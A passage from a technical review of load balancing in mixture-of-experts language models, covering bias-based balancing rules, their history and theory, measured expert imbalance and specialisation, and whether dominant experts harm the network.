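Bias balancing also sends tokens to experts that top-$k$ routing would otherwise never select. Suppose an expert's score always falls 0.5 short of the cutoff. With a step size of $u = 0.001$, its bias closes the gap in about 500 batches if the other scores and biases stay the same, and sooner if the busy experts' biases fall. Under softmax gradient descent, a suppressed expert recovers more and more slowly as its share shrinks. With bias balancing, its recovery depends only on the distance to the cutoff and the step size, and the expert doesn't have to produce a useful output first.

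The step size is a compromise between speed and stability. In the example, a step of 0.001 would need about 100 batches to balance the load. A step of 0.3 would never balance it, because each correction would overshoot and expert 1 would alternate between four tokens and one. Wang and colleagues saw both problems in a one-billion-parameter model. They settled on $u = 0.001$ after finding that the load stayed uneven early in training with $u = 0.0001$ and that the biases fluctuated late in training with $u = 0.01$.

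Their models had 64 routed experts, with six active per token. Replacing a balancing loss with biases reduced MaxVio on held-out text from 0.72 to 0.04 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Perplexity also fell slightly, but Teng and colleagues found that bias balancing led to worse benchmark scores than a balancing loss.

Two variations made little difference in the smaller model. Making the step proportional to the load error lowered MaxVio from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040, but raised perplexity by 0.01 to 0.03. Multiplying the scores by a correction instead of adding one also raised perplexity slightly. The proportional step was more useful with softmax scores, where changing one expert's score changes all the others.

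### The "conscience" of 1988

The basic idea is much older than sparse language models. In competitive learning, a method for sorting data into clusters, each unit of a network holds a vector. The unit whose vector is closest to an input wins, and its vector moves closer to that input. Units that start far from all the data may never win and so never learn, like an expert that receives no tokens.

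DeSieno (1988), in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, gave frequent winners a handicap. The method keeps a running average $p_i$ of the share of inputs that each unit wins, and computes

$$b_i = C\left(\frac{1}{N} - p_i\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The method subtracts this bias from the unit's distance to the input before choosing the winner. A unit that wins more than its share has a negative bias, so it has to be closer than its rivals by some margin to win again. As in bias balancing, the handicap changes who wins but not the direction in which the winner moves.

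The main difference is that Wang and colleagues' bias accumulates over time, while DeSieno's is proportional to the unit's current excess. DeSieno's bias therefore disappears when the shares become equal, so a unit that needs a lasting handicap has to keep a small excess. Wang and colleagues' bias can stay at −0.12, as in the example, after the excess has gone. They don't cite DeSieno, so they may have arrived at the idea independently.

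### Biases as prices

Han and Zhong showed that bias balancing is closely related to the auction. They attach a price to the equal-load condition in the assignment problem, which turns the objective into

$$\sum_{x}\sum_i \big(s_i(x) + b_i\big)z_i(x) \;-\; \frac{kT}{N}\sum_i b_i.$$

For fixed biases, the best assignment gives each token the $k$ experts with the highest $s_i(x)+b_i$, which is exactly how the router selects them. For a fixed assignment, the standard way to improve the prices is to change each one in proportion to the load error:

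$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \varepsilon_i\,(\bar n - n_i).$$

Setting $\varepsilon_i = u/|\bar n - n_i|$ gives Wang and colleagues' rule. Bias balancing therefore adjusts prices once per batch, whereas an auction would adjust them many times.

Han and Zhong proved that when scores stay fixed from batch to batch, tokens switch from overloaded to underloaded experts, and loads stay close to even after reaching that point. They also analysed scores drawn at random for each batch. In that case, for certain step sizes, the total expected shortfall against the best biases grows only logarithmically with the number of batches. Neither case fully describes a real model, whose scores also shift as the router and experts learn.

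Neitemeier and colleagues proved that one bias per expert can be enough to balance the load. For any batch that divides evenly among the experts, some set of biases makes the best balanced assignment a valid top-$k$ selection for every token, with ties as the only complication. In principle, good biases can therefore match the solution to the full assignment problem, but they are hard to find before the batch arrives.

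### Faster and gentler corrections

The fixed step works less well in layers with more experts and fewer selections per token. *ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared four methods in models with 18.9 billion parameters that select 3 of 768 experts. Complete collapse would give a MaxVio of 255. The last column shows how far the least-used expert's load falls below the average, where 1 means it receives nothing. The end figures are averages over layers and the last 1,000 steps.

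| Method | Highest MaxVio in any layer | MaxVio at the end | Largest shortfall at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 70.8 | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| Bias, fixed step | 211.2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Quantile Balancing | 31.1 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ID Balancing | 15.3 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

With the fixed step, the load in at least one layer came close to complete collapse before the biases corrected it. At the end, the busiest experts were no longer badly overloaded, but the least-used experts still received less load than under any other method.

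Quantile Balancing skips the gradual search and calculates each bias from the latest batch. Jianlin Su proposed it in February 2026 in a blog series that an unofficial translation calls *MoE World Tour*. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the $(k+1)$-th highest biased score on token $x$, roughly the value an expert has to beat. A balanced expert should beat it on a fraction $k/N$ of the tokens, so the method sets

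$$b_i \leftarrow -\operatorname{quantile}_{1-k/N}\{\,s_i(x) - \alpha(x)\,\}.$$

In the four-token example, expert 1 beats the cutoff by 0.7, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Half of these margins should stay positive, so the method gives expert 1 a bias of −0.3, the negative of their median. Expert 2's margins are all zero, so its bias stays at zero. This single update balances the next batch.

The calculation needs scores from the whole batch, which large training runs split across many devices. Averaging the devices' separate quantiles gives a different result from taking one quantile of all the data. Kimi K3's developers instead count how many margins fall into each of many narrow ranges, then combine the counts across devices to approximate the overall quantile. Neitemeier and colleagues found an efficient way to compute it exactly. In their model, MaxVio over the global batch was 0.92 with averaging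 and 0.74 with the exact quantile.

ID Balancing keeps the gradual search but scales each step. Let $e_i = (\bar n - n_i)/\bar n$ be the relative load error and $e_i'$ its value in the previous batch. In Jin and colleagues' main runs, each bias changed after every batch by

$$0.006\,e_i + 0.006\,g_i\,(e_i - e_i')$$

where $g_i$ is one if an existing imbalance has grown and zero otherwise. Ignoring the second term, an expert with 100 times the average load loses 0.594 in one update, while one that is 10% over loses only 0.0006. An idle expert gains just 0.006, because its load can't fall more than 100% below the average. The rule therefore restrains a runaway expert much faster than it revives an unused one.

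Quantile Balancing spread the load more evenly than ID Balancing in one test, which used a constant learning rate more than twice the usual peak and had 10 of 768 experts active. Quantile Balancing ended with a MaxVio of 0.50, ID Balancing with 0.64 and the fixed step with 1.38.

Other teams have changed the fixed step in similar ways. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the original rule failed to balance the load in a brain-imaging model. The paper's modified rule scales the step by the relative error, subtracts the average bias after each update and limits how large a bias can become. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps the sign rule with a step of 0.001 during the warm-up at the start of training, then gradually reduces the step to zero. The team reasoned that constant corrections do more harm once the routing has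 largely settled, since unusual batches could then disturb it.

The same biases apply to every text, so they can't prevent a single text from overloading a few experts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 therefore add a weak balancing loss within each sequence. The Beam model also uses a per-sequence loss, with a coefficient of 0.0005, which its developers describe as relatively high. They chose it to keep the load even on data unlike the original training text.

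Biases that stop adapting cause problems when the training data changes. DeepSeek's method freezes them when training continues on new data after the main run. In Jin and colleagues' test with 10 of 768 experts active, the average MaxVio was between 6 and 7 with frozen biases. ID Balancing, with steps a thousandth of the usual size, reduced it to 1.4, and its prediction loss stayed within 0.001 of the frozen version's in the second half of this phase.

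## How even are trained models, and what does evenness cost?

Balancing rules are hard to compare across papers because each team trains a different model on different text. Ahrac and colleagues avoided this by training one architecture four times on the same data, each time with a different routing rule. The model has about a billion parameters and nine sparse layers, each with two shared experts and 64 routed experts. Six of the routed experts process each token. Each run lasted 21,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens.

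Three of the runs used familiar rules: a balancing loss with a router z-loss, bias balancing, and bias balancing with a weak per-sequence loss. The fourth replaced the trained router with a form of clustering. Each expert has a centroid $c_i$, which is a running average of the token vectors it has received. A token's score depends on the angle between its vector and the centroid:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{c_i\cdot x}{\lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert} + b_i$$

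At each update, the centroid moves 1% of the way towards the average of the expert's latest tokens, and the bias $b_i$ follows the usual sign rule. No gradient reaches this router, so it gets no information about whether an expert's output improved a prediction.

| Routing rule | MaxVio | Perplexity, training | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss and z-loss | 0.526 | 15.09 | 20.54 | 11.82 |
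| Bias and per-sequence loss | 0.102 | 15.03 | 20.44 | 11.77 |
| Bias alone | 0.084 | 15.01 | 20.40 | 11.76 |
| Clustering router with bias | 0.037 | 15.40 | 21.01 | 12.09 |

Complete collapse would give a MaxVio of 9.7 in this model, and all four runs ended far below that. With biases instead of a balancing loss, MaxVio was 84% lower and training perplexity was 0.5% lower. Each rule had only one run, so such a small perplexity gap could be due to chance, but these results show no sign that a more even load makes predictions worse.

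The clustering router had the most even load and the worst predictions, with training perplexity 2.6% higher than under bias balancing. Evenness is unlikely to be the cause, since the bias run was already almost as even. Ahrac and colleagues compared the two models on 6.9 million held-out tokens. The clustering model's perplexity was about 6% higher when the token to be predicted was among the rarest tenth, but the same as the bias model's on the most common tokens. The gap between the models was also almost three times as large for tokens whose sixth- and seventh-ranked experts had nearly equal scores as for tokens where those scores were clearly different. This makes sense, because an average of past tokens describes typical tokens well but not rare ones or those that fall between two clusters.

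Much of what a router does may therefore be sorting tokens by similarity. We can't tell from the four runs how much, because none of them used fixed or random assignment, which would show how well the experts perform without that sorting.

### Similar directions, different choices

Router vectors in the same layer were also more alike after training with the balancing loss than with bias balancing. With the loss, the average cosine similarity between two of them was 0.63 in the first sparse layer, 0.63 in the middle one and 0.57 in the last, compared with 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with bias balancing. (Vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.) Ahrac and colleagues attribute the difference to the balancing loss, which adds some multiple of every token's vector to every router vector, including the component that most tokens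 share.

The load can still be even, because whatever the router vectors have in common has no effect on which experts win. Let $m$ be the average router vector in a layer and write each router vector as $w_j = m + d_j$. Expert $j$'s score is then

$$h_j(x) = m\cdot x + d_j\cdot x.$$

The first term is the same for every expert, so it changes neither the ranking nor the softmax shares. In the earlier four-expert example layer, adding $(-2,-2)$ to every router vector raises their average similarity from 0.28 to 0.89, but every token still goes to the same experts with the same gate weights.

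A balancing loss evens out the counts by changing the differences $d_j$. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) analyses a case in which every token vector is a shared vector $\mu$ plus an individual part. An expert whose router vector $w_j$ had a larger dot product with $\mu$ than the others' would have an advantage on every token. The paper proves, for a simplified loss and small scores, that $w_j\cdot\mu$ is almost the same for all experts near the loss's minimum. The common value can be large or small, so a balanced router's vectors may be very similar or hardly similar at all.

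The same property of softmax casts doubt on Ahrac and colleagues' explanation. Raising all of a token's scores by the same amount leaves the balancing loss unchanged, so the loss's gradients with respect to those scores add up to zero across the experts. Under plain gradient descent, the loss therefore cannot change the average router vector $m$.

The z-loss can give every router vector a component pointing away from the average token, because it pushes all the scores down together when they are near zero. The run with the balancing loss used a z-loss and the bias run did not, so the z-loss may account for much of the alignment. AdamW may also contribute, since its rescaled steps need not add up to zero even when the gradients do. Training a model with the balancing loss but no z-loss would help separate the two effects.

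Ahrac and colleagues also infer that aligned router vectors give the softmax less information to distinguish between experts. High similarity doesn't establish this, because the softmax cancels the part the vectors share. To test it, researchers would have to subtract the average router vector from each one and compare what remains. The small difference in perplexity suggests any harm was slight.

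### OLMoE's load during training

Mouzouni's withdrawn finding about OLMoE came from overlooking the same property. In the model, which penalises an expert more as its load rises, expert $i$ has a quality $q_i$, for which Mouzouni uses its average router score, and a share $\ell_i$ of the load that satisfies

$$\ell_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i - \gamma\,\ell_i}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of congestion and $\lambda$ is a temperature. Near an even load, congestion acts like raising the temperature by $\gamma/N$. For example, with 64 experts and $\lambda = 1$, a congestion strength of 6.4 is hard to distinguish from a 10% higher temperature.

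The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported three phases in which $\gamma$ rose from 14 to between 36 and 39 and later fell from 27 to 9. These phases mostly reflected the scores' common offset, because the method divided the scores by their average absolute value. Adding the same number to every score changes that average but not the routing. At training step 25,000, the estimate of $\gamma$ was 31.5 with the original scores, 76.0 after adding 0.5 to every score, and 46.8 after adding 1.

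In the November 2026 revision, Mouzouni fitted temperature and congestion together, using methods unaffected by a common offset. The best value of $\gamma$ was zero in 223 of 224 combinations of layer and checkpoint. OLMoE's balancing loss may still have had an effect, because training could have built that effect into the scores themselves.

The temperature that best converted average scores into loads was 0.95 at step 5,000, 0.90 at step 25,000 and 1.08 in the released model. Early in training, the load was therefore somewhat less even than the average scores implied, and by the end it was somewhat more even. Temperature alone describes the load only roughly. Its error on held-out text was about twice what sampling noise would produce, probably because one average score per expert cannot show how routing varies from token to token.

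Balance changed little while the temperature changed. MaxVio, calculated from the number of tokens each expert processed, was between 3.0 and 3.4 at every checkpoint, so the busiest expert in a typical layer processed at least half of the tokens. An even share would be 12.5%.

This figure is not comparable with the MaxVio of 0.526 in Ahrac and colleagues' run with a similar recipe, though it looks much worse. Loads tend to look less even in small samples, and Mouzouni used only 50 short texts with 673 tokens in all, while each batch in Ahrac and colleagues' study contained 2.4 million tokens.

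### Do some experts stay dominant?

Narrow samples also affect the evidence for the "standing committee" of experts that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted the questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, into nine subject areas and averaged the router's softmax shares within each area. They then took the experts that ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the areas and kept those with the best combinations of high and steady rank.

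Each layer's committee had one to five experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts held 70.5% of the total share. The highest figure was 67% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 44% in OLMoE.

Taken at face value, the results look like routing collapse. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, is 0 when all experts have equal shares and approaches 1 when a few have nearly everything. If the same $k$ of $N$ experts split everything equally, it would be $1 - k/N$. The measured Gini coefficients are slightly higher than that.

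| Model | Measured Gini coefficient | Same $k$ experts take everything |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.947 | 0.938 |

But Mouzouni's counts show that OLMoE's load, though uneven, is much more even than this. The results probably differ because the committee study, by default, recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end similarly, so the router could choose the same experts there even if the load over all tokens were even.

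The researchers repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the total share, but the members often differed from those on MMLU. The two committees share one expert in eight of the 14 layers listed for web text and none in the other six. Groups this small would rarely overlap by chance among 64 experts, so some experts seem to be widely used. The evidence for a fixed committee that serves every kind of input is much weaker.

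To test whether the committees matter, the researchers removed them from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%. They didn't remove other experts for comparison, so removing any experts with large shares at that token might have done similar damage. *The Illusion of Specialization* also suggests that balancing losses work against a model's natural organisation, but it doesn't compare models trained with and without such losses.

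Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found a related pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. In its later layers, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts. They then restricted each of the last two layers to the 12 experts it had used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts alone, but substantially when the text also included a response, so the removed experts mattered more for writing answers than for reading questions.

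### Indispensable experts

An expert can also be essential without having a large load. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for experts that produce extremely large output values. They counted an expert as a "super expert" if its largest value was in the top 0.5% for the model and more than a tenth of the model's maximum, and if it was in one of the layers where very large values first appear in the token vectors. Only three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B met these criteria.

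The researchers removed these experts and, for comparison, removed randomly chosen ones. The table shows average scores on the same nine benchmarks for the first three models and on five harder ones for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Super experts | Intact model | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
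| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly all its ability to solve these problems, although its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. A modest increase in average prediction error can therefore hide severe damage to longer reasoning.

Su and colleagues attribute the damage to a breakdown in attention. Attention heads often place much of their weight on a few tokens, called attention sinks, that carry little information. Super experts produce a few enormous values in the vectors of these tokens. Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated these values, and the attention sinks broke down.

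The super experts were the same before and after the models' later training stages and on different kinds of text. They matter because of what they do for certain tokens. An expert that processed only one sink token in each text would have a tiny load, yet every later token could depend on its output. Balancing rules act on token counts or routing shares, so they neither detect nor prevent this kind of dependence.

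### Do experts specialise in subjects?

Balancing may prevent experts from specialising, a harm that perplexity would hardly show. In support of this, Qiu and colleagues found that experts specialised less when the penalty acted on small batches. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest a reason. In a batch of only computer code, all the token vectors share a direction that marks them as code. The loss then pushes the router to ignore that direction, just as the router ignores $\mu$ in their proof. The next batch may be about law, and the loss pushes the router to ignore a different direction. In a large mixed batch, only some tokens are code, so the router can use the code direction to tell tokens apart.

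Their broader claim is that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its token vectors, and not from the router. The argument starts from the fact that scores are linear. For two tokens $x$ and $x'$, expert $j$'s scores differ by

$$h_j(x) - h_j(x') = w_j\cdot(x - x'),$$

so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The researchers confirmed this in five models. The converse often failed, because tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar scores too.

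Similar vectors don't always correspond to similar subjects. The researchers ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the sets of experts that handled 80% of each solution's routing. Two solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly as many as two solutions to different problems written by the same model, so the writer affected routing about as much as the problem did. Context also affects routing. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code, but in later layers the experts increasingly differed.

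The linear argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the router merely follows an arrangement that forms without it. The router's gradient also moves the token vectors, as Chi and colleagues showed in 2022, so the vectors and the router shape each other during training.

Chi and colleagues tracked the resulting crowding by measuring the ratio of the spread of token vectors within each expert's group to the spread between groups. The ratio fell during training in a model with a balancing loss and rose with their remedy. They interpreted the fall as representation collapse, but the ratio also falls when the groups move further apart, which could be a sign of healthy specialisation. Their remedy also improved benchmark scores, which is better evidence of harm.

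Later papers often cite their work when describing other failures. Ahrac and colleagues link "representation collapse" to routing that concentrates on fewer and fewer experts, while *The Illusion of Specialization* applies the term to experts that become redundant or inactive. The clustering router also uses part of the remedy, comparing only the directions of vectors.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives a more specific account of what experts respond to. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted its selection. They then grouped descriptions of the features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

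An expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster if the expert specialised in a single subject, and into about 16.6 if the features were random. The average was 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One mixed expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices.

One cluster per expert is too strict a standard for a balanced model, though. In both models, the average expert processes one eighth of all tokens, equivalent to about six clusters if all 50 were equally common. With an even load, every expert therefore has to handle several clusters. The observed average of about 11 is roughly halfway between six and the random figure, which suggests that experts group related features to some extent but also combine many unrelated ones.

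Lasy and colleagues propose two reasons for the combinations. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert's weights without much interference, and balancing over small batches spreads each subject across many experts, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also describe. Both reasons remain hypotheses, since the study analysed finished models and didn't train any with different balancing rules.

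The two accounts are compatible, because the features are components of the token vectors that determine routing. They differ mainly on how far people can understand the resulting specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think explaining it is at least as hard as explaining the arrangement of the vectors, which remains an open problem. Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe each expert from its features, and a second model use the description to predict when the router would select that expert.

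They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. The average was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most frequent tokens. Always predicting selection would score 0.26. The descriptions are therefore informative, but in gpt-oss-20b more than half of the predicted selections were wrong.

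Other studies seem to have found experts with clear subjects. Lasy and colleagues mention models that keep most of their coding ability after losing half their experts, experts that mostly process certain languages, and small sets of experts whose removal stops the model from refusing unsafe requests. They reply that these results show what an expert takes part in but don't rule out that it does other things too. An expert can be important for Spanish even if Spanish is only a small part of the text it processes.

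## Does a dominant expert gain at the network's expense?

A takeover can make a network worse without the leading expert benefiting from the harm. Some selfish genes do benefit from the harm they cause. They destroy the sperm that lack them, and this loss of fertility raises their share. An expert that gained load by harming the network would likewise be exploiting it. If a takeover only leaves other experts untrained, the harm is waste, and the leader would hold the same load even if that waste didn't make the network worse.

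### What the network loses

Kiselev tested whether accuracy falls when one expert dominates a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network sends each image of 8 × 8 pixels to one of two experts, which reduces the image's 64 numbers to four and uses those to score the ten digits. Kiselev added a constant bias in favour of one expert and trained the network from five random starts at each setting. As the bias grew, the load on the two experts became less even and accuracy on new images fell. With a balancing penalty, the load stayed closer to even and accuracy did not show the same drop.

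The damage from a takeover depends on how wide the experts are. Kiselev notes that if they are wide enough, one of them can do the whole task and a takeover hardly affects accuracy. The damage appears only when the network needed the capacity that went unused. The outside bias gives the favoured expert its load in both cases, so that expert gains nothing from the damage.

*OLMoE* describes a larger test, with no outside bias, that compared training with and without a balancing loss. Without the balancing loss, one expert in the first layer received all the tokens at first. A second expert later received some of them, while the other experts stayed almost unused, "dead weights" that occupied memory. The model trained this way had worse training and validation losses after only a few billion tokens. Unused capacity would also explain why Shazeer and colleagues' model predicted text worse without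 penalties.

### Why a harmful expert tends to lose tokens

The strongest argument against exploitation is that all the experts train on the same loss. A selfish gene can spread by getting into more of its carrier's sperm, without making the carrier more fertile. The prediction task gives an expert no comparable way to succeed, because the router's gradient raises a selected expert's score only when moving the output towards that expert would lower the loss.

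Suppose each score $h_i$ could move freely and gradient descent took very small steps. Each score would then change at the rate $-\partial L/\partial h_i$, and the loss would change at

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\right)^2 \le 0.$$

Every term is zero or negative, so no expert's rise in score adds to the loss. Xu and colleagues derive the corresponding result for their model with fixed experts and squared error.

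In real training, a step that helps on one token can also send an expert other tokens that it handles badly. Once the expert runs on those tokens, gradient descent lowers its score for them. Gains that harm the network therefore tend to reverse, whereas a gene that destroys rival sperm can keep spreading.

An expert also cannot directly influence its own router, because its output goes to later layers and so cannot change the score it receives in the same pass through the network. When a model generates text, an expert can affect the next word and therefore the tokens its router processes afterwards. This could in principle create a feedback loop when a model is trained on its own output, but ordinary pre-training uses fixed text.

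If leading experts gained at the network's expense, removing them should improve its predictions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports such a test on OLMoE. At 500 positions in Wikipedia text, the researchers removed the selected experts with the largest gate weights, one layer at a time. Removing only the top expert raised the average loss in all six layers tested, by between 0.009 and 0.082. (A rise of 0.01 increases perplexity by about 1%.) Removing the top seven of the eight selected experts raised it by between 0.020 and 0.431.

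Most tokens barely depended on these experts. Even with seven removed, the median increase was below 0.02 in every layer, and the large average in the last layer came from a minority of positions. The test is limited because the expert with the largest weight on a token is not necessarily the most used overall. The rest of the network also adapted to that expert during training, so removing it cannot show whether a different arrangement would have worked better from the start.

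There appears to be no published case of an expert that learned behaviour that raised both its load and the loss. The nearest example is in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which ranked a language model's experts by their contribution to arithmetic. Removing the lowest contributor raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems slightly above the original 65%. The paper attributes this to imperfect routing and gives no evidence that the expert had gained load through the harm it did. Removing the five lowest contributors lowered accuracy by 4% on average, so even this group was useful overall.

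*Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) also found that a model can improve after some of its experts are removed, even if the rest are not retrained. The paper hypothesizes that a simple one-layer router divides tokens less accurately among many experts than among fewer. A poor router would be enough to explain both results.

### What a shared loss leaves out

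A shared loss does not guarantee a good division of labour, because gradient descent follows only the effects of small changes to the current arrangement. Suppose one expert handles all the tokens with an average loss of 0.4, and two trained experts could divide them and reach 0.1. If the second expert is still untrained and would have a loss of 0.9 on its half, giving it those tokens would at first raise the average loss from 0.4 to 0.65, so gradient descent would not move towards that split. In a loose sense, the dominant expert does gain at the network's expense, since it keeps tokens that it would lose under the better arrangement.

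In one case that Xu and colleagues simulated, the shared loss stopped falling too early because some experts began with a share of exactly zero, which softmax gradient descent cannot change. The layer's output ended 0.48 away from the best that its fixed experts could produce, compared with 0.0025 when every expert in the same layer began with a positive share. A softmax never produces a share of exactly zero, but top-$k$ routing in effect does whenever it leaves an expert out.

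Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, measured how often better experts were available than those a trained router selected. They took mathematics solutions that a model had written and a check had confirmed as correct. For each token, they kept the model's parameters fixed and replaced the router's set of experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size in turn. They drew these sets from the 32 highest-scoring experts by adding random noise to the scores. They then ran the rest of the model with each set and recorded the probability the model gave to the solution's next token.

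The table shows results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight of 128 experts. It groups tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets.

| Average under alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's set ranked first | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
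| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The router's set of experts was not the best one for about 59% of tokens. Most of these were easy tokens, where the choice made almost no difference. On the hardest tokens, another set nearly always did better, and the best set raised the probability of the correct continuation by 20 percentage points.

These figures make the router look worse than it is, because the researchers picked the best of 33 sets after seeing the answer. If all the sets were equally good on average, the router's set would still rank first only 3% of the time. On the hardest tokens, the router's set ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30.3% expected by chance, so it was about as good as a typical alternative but rarely the best. Yoon and colleagues found the same broad pattern in three other models. For the hardest tokens, the gap between the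 router's set and the best one ranged from 12 to 25 percentage points. OLMoE's router did better than the others, ranking first on 6.4% of these tokens and in the top ten on 59%.

To test whether a better router could exploit the difference, they retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in gpt-oss-20b. On tokens that the model predicted poorly, they sampled alternative sets of experts and trained the router to prefer the best one if it beat the current choice. This changed less than 0.001% of the parameters. Both models then solved slightly more competition problems for most of the attempt counts tested.

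The improvement is real but small, and the token-level results are mixed. On a fixed set of solutions, the retrained router's choice of experts ranked first on 1.9% of the hardest tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the correct continuation on those tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Part of that drop may be due to a change in which tokens counted as hardest, since the grouping depends on the router's alternatives. The experiment supports the claim that some useful computation goes unselected, but it does not show that busy experts displace better ones, because Yoon and colleagues compared whole sets of experts.

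A better division of labour can also exist before the experts have finished learning. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Their reference router reserved four of 32 experts for each language. It applied this rule to the half or so of tokens that a classifier could most confidently match to a language, and learned where to send the rest. The model with this router predicted held-out text better than those with any of the learned routers they tested. When they forced every token to follow the language rule, the model did worse than with learned routing.

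Gradient descent had therefore not found a division that the same architecture could use. But the reference router had information about languages that the learned routers had to learn, and all the learned routers used some form of balancing. The shortfall is evidence that the routers learned imperfectly, but one expert's dominance was not necessarily the cause.

### Cheating, monopoly or overuse?

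Three models of the harm make different assumptions about how the leader gets its tokens and why the network suffers.

| Model | How the leader gains load | Why the network suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat | Its harmful behaviour attracts tokens | The behaviour raises the loss |
| Monopoly | An early lead brings more training | Rivals remain untrained |
| Overuse | Each token does better there for now | Too many different tokens share one expert |

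The cheat model has little support. There is no known case of it, and it predicts that giving a dominant expert more tokens would make the network worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in trained models in *Ban&Pick*. In the chat version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they forced the model to use each of the three busiest experts in each layer, in addition to its normal choices. Most of these experts made little difference to accuracy on Winogrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Three of them helped, and using all three together raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.4%.

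That gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best of many experts on the same test, and adding experts also adds computation. Their later method avoids the extra computation by replacing the lowest-weighted selected expert with an important one, but only when the important expert was already close to selection. It raised the average performance of Qwen3 models by 2.6%. Forcing a similar swap on every token was less reliable and lowered accuracy on two of three mathematics tests. Some busy experts therefore seem to receive too few tokens, which is the opposite of what the cheat model predicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the balancing loss holds down these experts' loads, and that routing settles at those loads before the experts have become good.

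Those models had trained with balancing, which might have limited the load of an expert that gains at the network's expense. If so, that load should grow when balancing is removed. *OLMoE* reports fine-tuning the finished model on instructions with and without the balancing loss. The average score was 54.0 without it and 52.8 with it. Without balancing, the measured imbalance barely changed on the instruction data, from 12.22 to 12.16, but rose from 13.85 to 14.85 on computer code. There was no general takeover, but this is a weak test because most of the routing had settled long before fine-tuning.

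The monopoly model fits the uneven load better. It explains why one expert in OLMoE's first layer could take every token while the others stayed idle, and why the leading expert can stay ahead without harmful behaviour. It also fits the finding in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that most assignments settle early, although assignments can settle without becoming uneven. But monopolies are not always permanent. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) reports that some experts recovered from collapse without a balancing loss, in a model that sent each whole text to two of four experts per layer. A second expert also gained tokens in OLMoE's unbalanced run.

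Overuse explains why a monopoly can be costly. The standard example is a shared pasture, where each herder gains by adding an animal but all the herders bear the cost of the worn grass. In a mixture layer, the expert corresponds to the pasture and the tokens to the animals, so the dominant expert is the thing overused and not the one that profits. When training on token $x'$ updates an expert's parameters $\theta$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on another token $x$ changes by approximately

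$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x').$$

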